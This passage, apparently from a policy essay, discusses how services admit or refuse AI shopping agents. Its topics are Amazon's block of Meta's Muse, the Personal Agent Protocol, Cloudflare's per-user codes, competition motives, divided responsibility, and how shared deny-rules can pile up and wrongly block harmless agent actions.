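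The ruling may not protect Muse. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided on the facts presented. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how Comet sends screenshots from the user's own computer and receives instructions in return. Muse runs on a remote computer, so a court might conclude that Meta, rather than the user, is accessing Amazon. The court also did not order Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the day after it blocked Muse, and Constantin observes that both actions rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

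By 25 November, Meta and Amazon were discussing an end to the block but had not reached a deal (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*).

### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a way for services and users to share control. According to the protocol's website, a company can currently either block an agent or let it sign in as the user and do anything the user can.

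Under the protocol, a company publishes a file describing how agents can connect. An agent can start as a guest, for example to search for hotel rooms. If the task needs an account, the user normally signs in on the company's page and lets the agent view the account, make changes, or both. The company decides which agents to admit and what they may do, and either side can withdraw access. Having users sign in on the company's page would address Amazon's complaint about passwords, although companies may also let an agent sign in with the user's login details.

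poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) explains that the draft published on 9 October offers only read and write access. A user cannot use these two settings to let an agent book rooms but never cancel them, so the agent's host has to enforce that limit. The protocol's supporters include Walmart, Shopify and OpenAI, but two days after the draft appeared, the partner announcements did not name Amazon, Google or Anthropic.

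In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026), the consultant Mark Neely expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions. Meta has an interest in defaults that admit Muse widely. The protocol also makes it easier for companies to refuse an agent, but it doesn't make refusals fairer, because companies can still admit one agent and refuse its rival.

### Acting against one user

Many people use the same agent, so a service that blocks it because of one fraudster also shuts out everyone else. If an agent has 10 million users and one in 10,000 is abusive, blocking it shuts out 1,000 abusers and 9,999,000 other people.

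Cloudflare, which protects websites and manages traffic to them, proposed a narrower method on 5 November. Its Hashed User ID is a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare argues that users and sites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities with or without an agent between them. It has announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies but has not named the members.

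The site has to trust the agent's operator to give each user a stable code and to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Giving a user the same code everywhere would also create a privacy risk, because sites could pool their records and one shop's ban could follow the person across the web. A shared list of banned people would need much stronger rights of appeal than a list of software packages.

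Cloudflare has an interest in the outcome because websites pay for its services. Its new controls let a site block agents only on pages with advertisements, which protects the site's income more than its users. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare already vets the bots and agents that its customers can recognise. Agent Community calls this both quality control and gatekeeping, since applicants must meet Cloudflare's policy and a minimum volume of traffic. The traffic requirement could exclude a new agent that behaves well.

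### Protecting customers or excluding a competitor

A service that refuses an agent is probably protecting its users if it names a problem the agent's maker could fix, lifts the refusal once the problem is fixed, and applies the same rule to its own agent. By this test, Amazon's reasons are mixed. Meta could make Muse identify itself and let users sign in on Amazon's page. Amazon's complaint about personalised pages is weaker, because some customers may prefer Muse's recommendations.

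Amazon could also lose advertising revenue, because a shopping agent could bypass its advertisements. Advertising earns it $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its revenue. Herrera reports that advertising and search results are two major issues in the talks, and that Amazon has AI shopping plans of its own. In its own case, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show users more advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). None of this shows that the concern about passwords is insincere. But if Amazon admits Muse in return for advertising without asking Meta to change how it handles passwords, the security explanation will be hard to believe.

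A shop may also have a fair commercial reason to refuse. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wants outside agents to offer a "fair exchange of value", and a shop that funds its website partly through advertising can reasonably ask who will replace that income. Competition authorities are better placed than a rule curator to decide whether a company of Amazon's size may insist on such an exchange.

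A curator should keep such refusals out of a shared list of dangerous targets. The agent's host can record that Amazon declines Muse, and the user can shop elsewhere. In AgentBound, a website's "deny" is final, which is reasonable for actions on that website. (Two of its three authors work at eBay, an online marketplace.) But Amazon's veto should not extend to what the agent does at other shops, such as looking for a lower price.

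### Gaps, blame and rules that only tighten

Dividing the work can leave some of it undone. A vendor may expect a standards body to write the rule on contacting the police, while the standards body expects governments to supply the contact addresses and governments expect the vendor to act. If a safeguard needs four bodies to do their part and each independently does so 95% of the time, it works only about 81% of the time. Any agreement to divide a policy should name one body that must act when no other body has taken responsibility for a problem.

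People harmed by a mistake may also find that everyone blames someone else. Joshi and colleagues describe this within single companies, where different teams own the model, the infrastructure and the policy, and none can reconstruct who authorised an action. Neely points out that a protocol can specify who gets access without settling who answers for an agent's errors. Signed receipts would help find the cause, but someone whose business has lost its customers should not have to investigate before being compensated. The company that enforces the rule could pay them and recover the money from whoever was at fault. Shops in many countries already deal with faulty goods this way.

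The most serious objection is that shared policies may only become stricter. When one body's "deny" overrides the others, any body can add a ban alone, but everyone who imposed it must agree to lift it. Suppose five bodies each add one rule a month, and each rule wrongly blocks one harmless tool call in 10,000. If the errors are independent and nobody removes a rule, the 180 rules in force after three years will block about 1.8% of harmless calls. An agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day will be wrongly blocked three or four times a day. Users may then switch the policy off and lose the good rules as well.

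Expiry dates slow this down. If every rule lapsed after a year unless someone showed it was still useful, at most 60 unconfirmed rules would be in force at once, and they would cause about one false block a day. The bodies could also agree on a maximum rate of false blocks for the whole policy. Once the policy reached that limit, a body would have to improve or remove an old rule before adding a new one.
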